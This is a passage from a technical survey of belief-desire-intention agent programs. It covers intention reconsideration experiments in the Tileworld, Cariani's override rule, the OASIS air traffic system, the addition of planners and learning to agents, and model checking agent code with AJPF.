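The single-minded program and the persistent goal also differ when the wind is uncertain. If the program considers a hundred winds possible and only one would make it late, it does not believe that 19:00 is reachable, because a belief must be true in every world the program considers possible. This is enough for the single-minded formula to let it give up. A persistent goal lasts until the program believes that it *will* miss 19:00, which requires all hundred winds to make it late. For an air traffic system, the persistent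 goal seems the better rule here, because one unlikely wind is a poor reason to abandon a landing time.

Blind commitment is hard to justify for any aircraft. Single-minded commitment, which the abstract interpreter loop described earlier resembles, is enough only if nobody will ever need to withdraw a goal. This is a serious restriction for stop orders as well as landing slots. None of the three strategies would have led Rosie to adjust the contrast control instead of replacing the tube, because replacing it was still possible and Rosie still wanted the display fixed. An agent therefore also needs a rule for when to reconsider its intentions because a better option has appeared.

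### Testing boldness on a grid

How bold an agent should be is partly an empirical question. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world for studying it. An agent moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes. It earns points for filling a hole, but holes appear and disappear as it works. The experimenter can control how fast this happens.

Their agent used a version of IRMA. Its override made the agent reconsider which hole to fill when a new hole was worth more than the current target by a set margin, v. One of their deliberation methods then compared the holes by "likely value". A hole's likely value is its points divided by the work needed to fill it, measured as the agent's distance from the hole plus twice each tile's distance from the hole.

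Three invented holes show how the two steps can disagree:

| Hole | Points | Steps from agent | Steps from hole to each tile | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 6 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 6/12 = 0.5 |
| New hole A | 9 | 10 | 4 and 6 | 9/30 = 0.3 |
| New hole B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5/3 ≈ 1.7 |

With v set at 2, hole A triggers the override because it is worth three points more than the target. The agent deliberates, finds that A is too much work, and carries on as before, so its caution was wasted. Hole B is worth one point less than the target, so the agent never considers it. This boldness is a mistake, because B's likely value is more than three times the target's.

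David Kinny and Michael Georgeff simplified the grid in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They removed the tiles, so an agent scored by reaching a hole. They ran five games for each setting and measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest possible score. Instead of using a filter, they varied how many steps an agent took before replanning. The cautious agent replanned after every step, a middle agent after four steps, and the bold agent only after finishing its plan.

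When planning took a long time, the bold agent did best. Arithmetic explains much of this result. Suppose a hole is eight steps away, each step takes one clock tick, and the agent cannot move while it plans.

| Time to make a plan | Bold | Every four steps | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ticks | 12 ticks | 16 ticks | 40 ticks |
| 1 tick | 9 ticks | 10 ticks | 16 ticks |

When each plan takes four ticks, the cautious agent takes more than three times as long as the bold agent to reach the hole, which may be gone by then. Kinny and Georgeff found that when planning took little time, the cautious agent did as well as the bold one in fast-changing worlds, where the bold agent kept walking towards holes that had already disappeared.

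They then made all the agents replan when their target vanished, and the bold agent did best at every rate of change. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, the original bold agent was blindly committed for the length of each plan, and checking whether the target still existed made it roughly single-minded. Much of the apparent advantage of caution in fast-changing worlds therefore came from noticing that a goal had become impossible, which a bold agent can do without reconsidering everything else.

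This result depends on how easy the check was in the grid. The agents had perfect knowledge of the whole grid's present state without any effort. Their plans were always correct, and they planned a route to only one hole at a time, so they never had to consider which hole would be best to visit first on a tour. An aircraft program would have to calculate whether 19:00 was still reachable, and the longer that took, the smaller the bold agent's advantage would probably be.

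In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison with the filter and override in a more complex grid. The agent had to maintain its fuel supply and could build stockpiles as well as fill holes. It earned more if the tiles' shapes matched the hole, and it burned fuel faster when it carried more tiles. These changes gave it more to deliberate about. Pollack tested fourteen levels of commitment at eleven rates of change, running 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination.

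The most committed agent scored modestly higher on average than the least committed one at all eleven rates. The difference was statistically significant at every rate except the slowest and the fastest. In the slowest world, scores varied too much to show a clear difference, because the agent could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly every task.

As the world changed faster, the benefit of commitment rose, peaked and then fell. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects, both of which grow with the rate of change. In a faster world there are more options to filter out and less time to deliberate about them, so filtering helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the tasks, so each good opportunity it filters out is a greater loss. Beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed did not improve its score.

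### Letting the agent decide when to deliberate

In all these experiments the designer fixed the agent's boldness in advance, which is a problem if nobody knows how fast the world will change. In 2001 Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, gave the agent a rule for deciding when to reconsider as it ran. They started from a theory by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action. The agent should deliberate if the expected improvement in what it does next outweighs the loss from the time spent deliberating.

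An agent cannot know that improvement before it has deliberated, so it has to estimate it. For the simplified Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge reduced the estimate to one comparison. The agent carries on if

distance to its target < average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

and otherwise it deliberates. The more holes have probably appeared, the closer the agent must be to its target to carry on.

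They compared this *adaptive* agent with a bold and a cautious one on a 20 × 20 grid where every hole was worth ten points. They varied the rate of change from 1 to 80 and the planning time from zero to four steps, and ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps for each setting. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was more effective than both others at every rate of change. The bold agent beat the cautious one when the world changed slowly, but the cautious one did better above a rate of about 28. The adaptive agent's lead over the bold one shrank as planning time increased. At four steps per plan the two were about equally effective, though the adaptive agent moved much less to get its score.

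The adaptive agent also replanned sooner when planning took longer, which seems backwards if commitment is meant to save planning time. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during longer planning, so the agent's plans go out of date sooner. That may be true, but their rule has no term for planning time. The agent was presumably responding to the extra holes that appeared while it planned, without weighing them against the time another plan would take. It also had to be told how often holes appear, and this rate never changed during a game.

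Cariani objects that the rule uses an arbitrary selection of facts, including the agent's position on the grid but not the positions of the new holes. On a 20 × 20 grid with diagonal moves, the average distance to a square is about 13 steps from a corner and 7 from the centre. After two new holes appear, an agent five steps from its target would carry on if it were in a corner and deliberate if it were in the centre. This makes some sense, because a new hole is likely to be closer to an agent in the centre. But the agent would respond the same way whether the new holes were next to it or on the far side of the grid. Cariani also doubts that following such a rule counts as reasoning about reasoning in any interesting sense, since the agent only runs a simple test on its surroundings.

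### How far from the best decision?

Comparing bold agents with cautious ones shows which perform better, but both might fall far short of the best possible performance. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to measure this gap with a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each result and the reward for every action in every state of the world. A program can use this model to compute a *policy*, which specifies the best action in every state. An agent that follows a policy does not need to form or reconsider intentions, because the policy already specifies what to do in whatever state arises.

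The difficulty is the number of states. On an *n* × *n* grid, the agent can be in any of *n*² squares and each square may or may not contain a hole, so there are *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states. This is about a million for a 4 × 4 grid, 839 million for 5 × 5 and nearly 3 × 10¹⁶ for 7 × 7. Simari and Parsons put the practical limit at 4 × 4 or 5 × 5.

For larger grids they had to simplify the problem. One method computed a policy that considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. With three, the 7 × 7 grid has fewer than a million states. Another joined four solved 4 × 4 grids into a window that moves with the agent, which can then see only three squares in any direction. They compared these approximations with Schut's adaptive BDI agent, running each model twenty times at each rate of change.

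On the 7 × 7 grid, the three-hole policy beat the BDI agent even when planning took the BDI agent no time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did much better than the approximate policies in worlds that changed slowly and was never worse, even though it now took two steps to make each plan. It could consider every hole on the grid, while the policies covered only a small part of it.

Simari and Parsons call the work preliminary and their approximations crude, so a better approximation might have won on the large grid too. The experiment still supports the argument that intentions are for agents with limited time to compute. A program that can work out nearly everything in advance does worse if it commits to a plan, but when it can't, picking a target and sticking to it can do better than a poor approximation to the ideal. Simari and Parsons's later book, *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention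 Model*, also connects the two approaches by showing how to derive a set of intentions from a policy, and a policy from a set of intentions.

### Cariani's rule

In 2024 Cariani asked what the override should contain, a question Bratman and colleagues had left to the designer. He wants a rule that is precise enough to program, works for any task and takes almost no computation to apply. A rule of replanning at fixed intervals works for any task and takes little computation to apply, but it ignores what has changed. Pollack and Ringuette's margin of points also takes little computation, but it works only where points are what matters. For example, an agent that needs to reach a fixed total as soon as possible, and is one point short, should fill a one-point hole beside it rather than a more valuable one far away.

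Cariani argues that working out overall desirability is most of deliberation, and so rejects the obvious generalisation, which is to reconsider if the new option is more desirable overall by some margin.

He proposes that the agent look at the separate factors that make an option desirable, which he calls determinants, and only at those it can assess for little or no effort. In the Tileworld these might be a hole's points and its distance. The agent reconsiders if the new option is much better than the current one on *any* of them, that is, if for at least one known determinant dᵢ

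dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ

where τᵢ is a threshold for that determinant. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which points are the only determinant.

A small test can use the invented holes plus a hole C, which is worth 8 points and is two steps away, with two tiles each one step from it. Its likely value is 8/6, or about 1.3, so the agent should switch to B or C but not to A. For this test, Cariani's rule is set to respond to a hole that is worth over two points more or is more than two steps closer.

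| Rule | Hole A (worse) | Hole B (better) | Hole C (better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the plan first | Ignores it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Replan after every step | Wastes a deliberation | Finds it | Finds it |
| More than two points richer | Wastes a deliberation | Misses it | Misses it |
| Compare overall likely value | Ignores it | Finds it | Finds it, but each check repeats the work of deliberating |
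| Cariani's rule | Wastes a deliberation | Finds it | Misses it |

With Cariani's rule, the agent finds B because the rule counts distance, which the points rule ignores, and B is three steps closer than the target. It still wastes a deliberation on A, because adding determinants to a rule can only give the agent more occasions to reconsider. With the same threshold for points, an agent using Cariani's rule will miss fewer good options than one using the points rule but will never deliberate less. To reduce deliberation, the designer would have to raise the thresholds, and Cariani doesn't say how to set them.

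Hole C is better than the target in points, distance and how close its tiles are, but by only two on each, so no single difference is large enough to count. A rule that examines one factor at a time will miss options whose advantages are spread over several. The designer could add a determinant that combines the factors. Cariani allows such additions, and in his example the goal of reaching a fixed total becomes a determinant. But as a determinant combines more factors, the override comes closer to full deliberation.

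His other suggestion may help with this. The agent could keep a rough model of its own preferences and use it only to decide when to reconsider, while using its full preferences to decide what to do. He takes the idea from software that explains a complicated algorithm's decisions by fitting a simpler model to them afterwards. Critics of such software object that the simpler model can misrepresent the algorithm. That matters less here, because an error in the rough model leads only to a wasted deliberation or a missed option, as any override sometimes will. Cariani has not yet tested the rule in simulations, and says it is urgent to compare it with its rivals there.

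The formal version of the rule also has a gap. An option can trigger the override only if it answers the same question as something the agent already intends, such as which hole to fill next. If Rosie smells smoke on the way to the display, raising the alarm answers no question in its plan, so the option stays filtered out. Cariani expects such new questions to come up in ordinary deliberation. But in his formal sketch, the only other options an agent deliberates about are those that help it carry out its existing intentions, and raising the alarm would not help Rosie replace the tube. IRMA handles the case more easily because its opportunity analyser can propose raising the alarm and the designer can make smoke a condition for overriding the filter.

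## Systems in use and the limits of hand-written plans

The Tileworld experiments compare degrees of commitment, but the grid is too simple to show whether a BDI program is worth building for a real job. Rao and Georgeff addressed that question by pointing to working systems, with OASIS as their main example.

### OASIS and the other early systems

Besides the agents for individual aircraft, OASIS had several global agents, including a sequencer, a wind modeller, a coordinator and a trajectory checker. The sequencer had more than one method for calculating the landing order from aircraft performance, required separation, wind, runway assignments and a cost function. The system then gave instructions to flow controllers.

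Georgeff later argued that dividing a system this way keeps uncertainty from spreading, because each agent deals locally with the changes that affect it. For example, a gust at QF001's next waypoint concerns only QF001's agent unless the aircraft can no longer make its slot.

The 1995 paper describes OASIS as still under evaluation at Sydney. It shows that a BDI system of seventy or eighty agents could run on live data. It gives no figures for delays avoided or for how often controllers would have accepted the proposed sequence, so it does not show that OASIS managed traffic better than the existing methods.

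Rao and Georgeff also list fault diagnosis on the space shuttle, telecommunications network management, air-combat modelling and business process management. They give a measurement only for the air-combat simulation. Plans replaced Fortran rules that modelled pilots' reasoning, and the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day.

This is a large improvement, but the figure comes from the developers and covers only one system. It measures turnaround, which can include waiting for a programmer as well as programming. Rao and Georgeff credit the improvement to users being able to write down what they know without learning a low-level language, and another high-level rule language might have done the same. The figure also doesn't measure whether the changes were correct, which matters because a new plan rule can interfere with an old one, as R5 did with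 R2.

Milind Tambe, from the group behind the rival architecture Soar, gave some outside confirmation that BDI systems had reached several large applications. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, records his remarks from a panel discussion in the late 1990s. He noted that both architectures had been used for air-combat simulation, so BDI was not the only design that could do the job. But he also thought the two were compatible, since Soar's selected operators work much like intentions and Soar drops them under similar conditions.

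Martha Pollack, another of the speakers, cautioned that a successful PRS application is evidence for Bratman's theory only if the application follows that theory. PRS is a programming environment, and a designer can use it to build an agent that does not filter its options in the way Bratman recommends.

### Why BDI languages stayed a specialist tool

The same panel was asked what it would take to bring BDI to mainstream software engineers. Its organisers suggested several obstacles: the principles had hardly changed since the mid-1980s, the basic model made no provision for learning or for dealing with other agents, and BDI programming lacked a well-understood model of computation like that of logic programming. Languages with formal definitions have since partly addressed the last of these.

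Pollack did not accept that BDI agents were inherently bad at learning. She thought Bratman's theory only had to be compatible with learning, not explain it. She was more worried about the lack of algorithms. Researchers had studied commitment at length, but had done much less on how an agent should weigh an option given its existing plans, or when it should fill in the details of a partial plan. She thought formal theories would have little impact unless they supported specific algorithms for such tasks.

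Georgeff thought that agents would enter mainstream computing only if their supporters could show them coping with problems that defeated conventional software. The air-combat figure doesn't show this, because the Fortran version also worked, although it was slow to modify.

By 2020, Bordini and colleagues were responding to a new challenge to BDI languages, the claim that developers would soon train intelligent systems instead of programming them. They argue that agents written in BDI languages are faster to develop than learned programs and easier to understand and verify. They also report that work on the languages had shifted towards modularity, testing, debugging and frameworks robust enough for real-world programming, most of which programmers in other languages have long had.

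In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) found no framework that connects advanced learned perception to popular agent languages such as Jason, and they call for links to standard machine-learning software such as PyTorch. They also repeat a complaint by Alessandro Ricci and colleagues that people who build agents from learned models increasingly treat beliefs, desires and intentions as unnecessary.

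All these explanations come from researchers in the field, who are better able to say what the languages lack than why a particular company chose something else.

### When the rules run out

A BDI agent of the kind described so far can do only what its plan rules provide for. The aircraft agents in OASIS, for example, had plans only for the most fuel-efficient trajectories. If an aircraft could arrive on time only by flying low at full speed, its agent could not choose to do so, even if missing its slot would cost far more than the extra fuel.

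In that case the designers left the option out on purpose, but more often an option is missing because nobody thought of it. Under the rules L1 to L4 given earlier, QF001 can lose three minutes by slowing down, flying a longer path or swapping slots with the flight ahead. Suppose the crew refuses to slow down, other traffic blocks the longer path and there is no flight ahead. The program has no rule left and its goal fails, although a human controller would have the aircraft circle for three minutes. The program may have a rule for circling, written for when the runway is closed, but none of its rules for getting a slot uses it.

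Georgeff defends stored plans, like stored intentions, on the grounds that an agent with limited computing power cannot work out every plan from first principles. But the designer must then foresee the situations the agent will face. Researchers have tried to reduce this work by giving agents a planner or the ability to learn.

### Simulating plans before choosing one

The most cautious use of a planner leaves the plan library unchanged and only helps the agent choose from it. CANPlan, which Sardiña, de Silva and Padgham published in 2006, uses a hierarchical task network (HTN) planner, which breaks a task into smaller tasks using stored recipes, much as a BDI interpreter breaks a goal into subgoals. But the planner does this in simulation, so it can back out of a bad choice before the agent acts.

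Suppose an agent has 500 dollars to arrange a holiday, and its library contains plans for booking two different flights:

| Flight | Fare | Transfer | Hotel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a remote airport | 100 | 250 | 200 | 550 |
| To a nearby airport | 220 | 30 | 200 | 450 |

An agent that always tries the cheapest flight first will buy a ticket to a remote airport and later find that it cannot pay for the hotel. If it simulates the whole trip before booking, it will choose another flight. Sardiña and colleagues recommend such lookahead when a wrong step uses up resources, cannot be undone or has unwanted side effects, and when simulating a step is quicker than taking it. In CANPlan, the programmer marks where the agent should look ahead.

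This makes the agent only slightly less predictable. Someone who expected it to choose the cheapest flight would be wrong this time, but both flights are in the library, and anyone can repeat the simulation. Lookahead can even make an agent easier to follow, because the agent has a complete plan before it starts. Researchers at LAAS-CNRS in France used an HTN planner with a PRS-based controller for robots that work alongside people. The planner divides the finished plan into actions for the robot and the person, and the robot tells the person aloud what to do.

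Lookahead would not have helped QF001, however, since every plan in its library had failed or was unusable.

### Composing a plan that nobody wrote

For such cases the agent needs a planner that can put steps together in a new order. AgentSpeak(PL), which Meneguzzi and Luck introduced in 2007, uses one as a last resort. Suppose that QF001's goal is the condition on_slot and that its program has two further rules:

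```
H1   +!hold       : area_free    <- ask(circle)
H2   +!clear_area : holding(C)   <- move_away(C)
```

The programmer wrote rule H1 for closed runways and rule H2 for emergencies, when an aircraft in trouble needs the holding area at once. AgentSpeak(PL) also requires the programmer to note each rule's expected effects. H1 is expected to get QF001 to its slot, and H2 is expected to free the holding area, where flight C is now circling.

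Once the ordinary rules have failed, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It takes its current beliefs as the starting state and on_slot as the state to reach.
2. It turns each plan rule into an operator for the planner. The rule's context condition becomes the operator's precondition.
3. The planner looks for a sequence that leads from one state to the other. It can't start with H1, because the area is occupied. It can start with H2, which frees the area, and then use H1.
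4. The program makes these two steps the body of a new rule.
5. It works backwards to find the new rule's context condition. H1 needs a free area, which H2 provides, and H2 needs a flight to be holding there. The condition is therefore holding(C).
6. It adds the rule to its library and carries it out.

The result is a fourth way for QF001 to get its slot:

```
H3   +!on_slot : holding(C)   <- !clear_area; !hold
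```

Because QF001 was three minutes early, the program solved its problem by diverting flight C, using a procedure meant for emergencies. When the earlier program delayed flight B, the rule responsible, L2, was already in the library for anyone to find, whereas H3 did not exist until this problem arose. The goal, H1 and H2 are as readable as before, but nobody had listed this combination as a way of reaching the goal.

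A reader could in principle work out the list, since the planner uses only the operators it has, but ten operators can form 11,110 sequences of up to four steps. Most of these will be useless, but which ones work depends on the agent's beliefs at the time, and twenty yes-or-no beliefs allow more than a million combinations. The designer could protect flight C by adding its punctuality to the goal. This works only if the effects of H2 mention the delay, because otherwise the planner cannot take it into account.

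Other designs vary in how much of the programmer's structure they keep. De Silva, Sardiña and Padgham's 2009 framework builds plans from whole goals, and calculates each goal's effects from the rules for achieving it. The agent then carries out each step with its ordinary rules and can try another rule if one fails. Plans built from such large steps can include unnecessary actions. In the framework's Mars rover example, the rover disconnects after sending the results for one rock, then reconnects to send the results for the next. The framework therefore breaks some steps into smaller ones and removes the unnecessary parts, while keeping as much of the original structure as it can. A reader can still recognise the steps, although their order is new.

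By contrast, X-BDI, which Móra and colleagues built in 1999, has no library of complete plans, only descriptions of actions. It also uses planning to choose which desires to pursue, adopting a set of desires only if it can find a way to achieve them together. Predicting such an agent's goals, as well as its methods, therefore requires knowing which plans its planner will find.

Only a few small experiments have tested whether planning is worthwhile. In 2004 de Silva and Padgham gave the same problems to JACK and to the HTN planner JSHOP. In an unchanging world, the time JACK took grew in proportion to problem size, while JSHOP's time grew faster, as a polynomial. They tested only one system of each kind, so the difference may partly reflect how well each was programmed.

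Dekker and de Silva (2006) simulated a team of 21 agents collecting 100 objects on a 32 × 32 grid with 12 obstacles. The team finished soonest when each agent planned for only 50 steps, the minimum, which made it behave almost like an ordinary BDI agent. When the agents could think faster, planning for 500 steps became worthwhile. This agrees with the results on reconsideration, where thinking longer also helped only when thinking was quick. It also suggests that the case for relying on stored plans weakens as computing gets faster.

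### Learning when a plan works

A planner needs someone to describe what each action does. A learning agent can instead find out from experience which plans work. The best-developed method keeps the programmer's plans and learns their context conditions. Erduran's *Machine Learning for Cognitive BDI Agents* traces this method from work by Airiau and colleagues in 2009 to a series of papers by Singh and colleagues.

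Each time the agent uses a plan, it records the state of the world, the details of the event that triggered the plan, and whether the plan succeeded. From these records it builds a decision tree for the plan, a series of questions about the situation that ends in an estimated chance of success. It rebuilds the tree as new records arrive. Suppose QF001's program has used two of its rules forty times each, and has learned that the aircraft's height matters:

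| Situation | Slowing down worked | A longer path worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising high | 4 of 20 times | 15 of 20 times |
| Already descending | 18 of 20 times | 12 of 20 times |

The programmer's version always tries to slow down first. The learning version chooses at random, favouring the plan more likely to succeed. If it weights the plans in proportion to their success rates, it will choose the longer path 79% of the time when the aircraft is high and 40% of the time when it is descending. The randomness is deliberate, because a plan's recorded success rate can't improve if the agent never tries the plan again.

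Early records can be misleading, particularly for a plan with subgoals, which may have failed only because the agent chose a poor rule for one of them. A plan with two subgoals and three rules for each can be carried out in nine ways. Singh and colleagues therefore have the agent trust a tree more as it gathers data on more of these ways. The designer also chooses which facts about the world go into the records, so the tree cannot take the crew's fuel state into account if the designer leaves it out, even when it matters.

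Every plan is still in the library, and a person can read the decision tree, but the tree may change after they have read it. The designer can limit this risk by keeping the hand-written context condition and letting the tree only add restrictions to it, so that the agent never uses a plan in a situation the programmer ruled out.

Agents can also learn the choice between plans directly, from rewards. Agiollo and Omicini describe work that uses Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of how much reward each plan will bring and adjusts it after each attempt. In a simplified version,

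new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose the reward is 1 if QF001 makes its slot and 0 if it doesn't. Losing time succeeds in 70% of cases, so its estimate settles at around 0.7. The estimate for swapping slots with the flight ahead starts at 0.5, but swapping always works. After five swaps its estimate passes 0.7, and the program begins to choose it over losing time. A plan written as a fallback has become the normal way to get a slot, although nobody edited a rule. This disadvantages other flights, which the reward doesn't take into account.

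### Learning the behaviour itself

Some researchers also have the agent learn its plans. Of the 98 works that Agiollo and Omicini review, 62 concern planning, and 51 of those generate plans, many with language models. Others use older techniques such as reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to the rewards it brings. Tan and colleagues use it to generate plans in BDI-FALCON.

In the extreme case, a network would receive QF001's position, the wind and the goal of 19:00, and would issue a new speed and heading every few seconds. Anyone could still read the goal, but the possible means would be whatever the network produced, and the practical way to learn about them would be to run it on many cases and watch. Agiollo and Omicini say that such black-box models leave almost no room for verifying or patching an agent. They add that if a network also represents the agent's intentions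 as lists of numbers, nobody can check what those intentions are.

A designer can avoid some of this by keeping the learned part outside the agent's own rules. Montagna and colleagues (2021) connected a Jason agent to a decision-tree service that recommends actions. The agent receives these recommendations as beliefs and decides whether to follow them or rely on knowledge written by experts. For QF001, a learned service could recommend a swap while a hand-written rule decided whether the swap was acceptable. The possible means would stay in the library, but the agent would again be limited to what its programmers had foreseen.

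There is little evidence yet of how well learning BDI agents perform outside the laboratory. Erduran describes most of the work as demonstrations with preliminary results. Agiollo and Omicini found public code for 38 of the 98 works they reviewed, and all but seven of the 38 used language models.

They also found that only 25 of the 98 allow the learned part to keep learning while the agent runs. They regard this as a serious weakness, because a model trained once goes out of date as the world changes. But a fixed model helps anyone who has to predict the agent, because tests done before use will still describe it a year later. Each update to a model that keeps learning may make earlier tests obsolete.

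## Proving and testing what a BDI agent will do

A test shows how an agent behaves in one situation. To show that an aircraft program will never request the wrong speed, its designer has to cover every situation it could meet. If the program consists of written rules, a computer can sometimes do this by *model checking*. The checker starts from the program's first state, works out every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. A state includes everything that affects the next step, such as the program's beliefs, waiting events and half-finished intentions. If any run breaks a property the designer has stated, the checker reports that run step by step. If it covers every state without finding such a run, this proves that the program always satisfies the property.

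### From a model of the agent to its code

Rao and Georgeff proposed model checking for BDI agents in *A Model-Theoretic Approach to the Verification of Situated Reasoning Systems* (1993). The designer specifies an agent's commitment strategy and the constraints on its beliefs, desires and intentions, such as a version of realism, then checks whether such an agent has the required property. Checking one given model is easier than deciding satisfiability, which requires searching for a model. The time required grows linearly for one of their logics and polynomially for another.

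But this method checks a description of the agent. A proof about the description might not hold for a working program, because the program's stacks of plans need not obey the axioms.

Later researchers checked the agent's code more directly. According to *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016), an early method translated AgentSpeak programs into Promela or Java so that the existing checkers Spin and Java PathFinder could examine them. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, check the agent program itself. They write agents in Gwendolen, a BDI language whose plan rules have the same three parts as those of AgentSpeak(L), and run them on Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). AJPF executes the agent's actual code, records each point where the run could have gone differently, then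 goes back and tries the alternatives. This is much slower than checking a simplified model.

### A property for the aircraft program

AJPF's property language adds five operators to the temporal ones:

| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B f | The agent's interpreter can derive f from its stored beliefs |
| G f | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I f | f is one of the agent's goals, and the agent has selected a plan for it |
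| A f | f is the agent's latest action |
| P f | f is true in the agent's surroundings, which may be simulated |

These definitions are more limited than those of the BDI logics. The agent believes only what its interpreter can derive, which avoids the problem of logical omniscience. But the language can't express a general rule about all aircraft, so the designer has to list the aircraft one by one.

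For the five-rule aircraft program traced earlier, one property worth checking is that whenever the program requests a low speed, it believes that the headwind is light:

□(A ask(slow) → B wind(light))

Suppose the wind is light at first, a report of strong wind may arrive on any pass from 2 to 5 or not at all, and the interpreter always runs the newest intention. The checker then has five runs to explore:

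| Strong wind reported | Speeds the program requests | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Low, in a light wind | Holds |
| On pass 2 | High, twice | Holds |
| On pass 3 | High, then low in a strong wind | Broken |
| On pass 4 | Low in a light wind, then high | Holds |
| On pass 5 | Low in a light wind, then high | Holds |

The checker would return the earlier trace, which has the report on pass 3 and shows the fault in R2. A tester who tried the wind change on any other pass would have found nothing wrong.

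The table treats A ask(slow) as true only on the pass in which the program makes the request. Under AJPF's definition it stays true until the next action, so a wind report that arrived immediately after a sensible request would also violate the property, and the designer would have to reword the formula. A badly worded formula can also leave faults undetected. Dennis and colleagues say that one of their properties rules out a lead satellite assigning another satellite to two positions at once, but the printed formula rules out only assigning it to all three. This may be a misprint, but a checker given that formula would not detect the mismatch with the description.

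*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) also relies on Gwendolen and AJPF. It suggests translating the formulas into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can compare them with the system's requirements.

### Satellites in formation

The satellites come from Dennis and colleagues' most detailed case study. They form a line or a square in low Earth orbit, where a ground station can contact them for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass. On each satellite, a Gwendolen agent makes decisions, and conventional control software flies the satellite. The engineers wrote the agents without verification in mind and had already tested them in simulation and on a physical test bed.

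To check an agent without its satellite, Dennis and colleagues listed the beliefs it could receive from outside, such as that it is close to its position or that a thruster has broken. Each time the agent acted, a stand-in for the outside world gave it a random subset of these beliefs, and AJPF explored every possible subset. Two beliefs give four possible subsets after each action, and eight give 256. The table shows some of the results from runs on a dual-core laptop.

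| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With no broken thrusters, if planning and flying succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding the middle position | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, but one thruster can break and the agent can always repair it | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| With three thrusters that can break, if planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
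| If every satellite responds, the leader eventually believes that they have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| If every satellite responds, then whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The analysis exposed faults that the engineers had missed when they tested the code in the usual ways. For example, the agent had no suitable rule for responding if it learned of a broken thruster after aborting its manoeuvre, or if a thruster broke again after a repair. Dennis and colleagues added plan rules for these cases. Finding such faults is the study's best evidence that model checking is worth the effort.

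Dennis and colleagues could not check the repair property when all three thrusters could break, because there were too many states. To reduce the work, they checked the leader and a follower separately and left thruster failures out of the team's analysis. Their results also assume that no other agent sends false messages.

*Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) still considers scale a serious problem, because model checking several agents together can be as impractical as testing most of their behaviour. It recommends proof assistants, programs in which a person constructs a proof and the computer checks each step. Such proofs can be more general, but Dennis and colleagues warn that theorem proving usually takes a long time and requires highly skilled users.

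### Proofs about choices

All the satellite results concern what an agent comes to believe. Dennis and colleagues deliberately aim to prove □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening, in order to show that it never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. To prove □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, they would have needed an accurate model of everything around the agent.

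Their cruise-control example shows what this leaves out. They proved that a car's agent accelerates only when it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front:

□(A accelerate → B safe)

If a faulty sensor always reported a safe distance, the agent would still satisfy this formula while driving into the car in front.

Dennis and colleagues reply that a proof about the agent separates faulty decisions from faults in sensing and control, which other methods can then address. In the cruise-control case, another team had already proved that cars don't collide if they accelerate only when a certain distance formula allows it. Dennis and colleagues only had to show that the agent's additional goals, such as driving at the speed limit and returning to the left lane, never led it to break that rule. If such a car crashed, investigators could concentrate on the distance measurement, the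 calculation and the brakes.

Their search-and-rescue example shows how to get from beliefs to outcomes. A robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried in rubble. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares. To prove that the robot *finds* the person, Dennis and colleagues had to add three assumptions:

- The robot believes it can see the person exactly when they are in the same square.
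- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person does not move.

Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the person might keep missing each other.

Stating the assumptions is better than hiding them in a simulation, where most users would never find them. But they are very strong. The sensors have to be right every time, and if each reading has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that a hundred in a row are right is only about 13%. Dennis and colleagues accept that nobody could realistically guarantee these assumptions, and they wanted to extend the method to give probabilities. Until it does, the conclusion that the robot will find the person is much less certain than the proof about its decisions.

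Other projects use AJPF in a similar way. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), a contract states what the decision-making part of a robot guarantees, and AJPF checks that the part's program meets it. *Safe-ROS* (2025) makes a BDI agent responsible for a robot's safety and checks that agent. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) also uses AJPF, and *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applies it to robots that must make ethical choices. A proof about an ethical robot's choices has the same limit as the other proofs, since a robot that picks the option it believes least harmful may be wrong about the harm.

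### How many ways can a small program run?

Most developers rely on testing. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculated how many tests it would take to cover every possible run of a BDI program.

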